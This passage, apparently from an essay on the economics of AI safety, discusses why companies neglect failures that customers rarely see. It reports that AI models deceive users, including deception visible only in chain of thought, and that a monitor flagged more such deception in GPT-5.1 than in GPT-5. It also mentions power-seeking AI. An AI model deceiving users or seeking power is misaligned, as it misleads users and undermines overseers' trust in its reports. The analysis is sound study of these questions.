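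OpenAI also looks for failures that users can't see, such as deception that shows up only in a model's chain of thought. By its measure, GPT-5 deceived users less often than o3. This is good evidence that companies work on some problems that customers don't complain about. But programmers dislike software that falsely reports a job as finished, so this kind of honesty also has commercial value.

Delaney and colleagues identified three areas that companies seemed likely to go on neglecting:

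- Building small models with dangerous traits, such as deceptiveness, in order to study them. This could alarm the public or expose a company to legal claims without improving a product.
- Preventing harm from interactions between AI systems. If several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame.
- Designing AI that is safe for theoretical reasons instead of relying on tests. This could take many years, and the result might be less capable than existing models.

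They were more hopeful about research on AI systems that seek power, because companies would have a reason to act once the problem became visible. But they noted that some remedies would make AI agents less useful, since an agent that runs a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue goals persistently. Reducing hallucination, by contrast, mostly makes a model more useful.

In the economic model, all these cases have a low *v*, because customers lose little until something goes badly wrong. For any given cost of improvement, the company therefore stops work at a higher failure rate than it would if customers punished failures more. Developers also had millions of small hallucinations to learn from, whereas they get few warnings of a rare, serious failure, and the first warning could be a disaster.

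A fall in visible errors might make hidden failures worse if it leads customers and lawmakers to relax. The history of hallucination doesn't show whether this happens, but it includes one problem that users had little chance of noticing. OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in real conversations more than three times as often for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-5, though the two tests may not be comparable. Customers could learn of the increase only because OpenAI chose to publish the figure in the system card for the next model.
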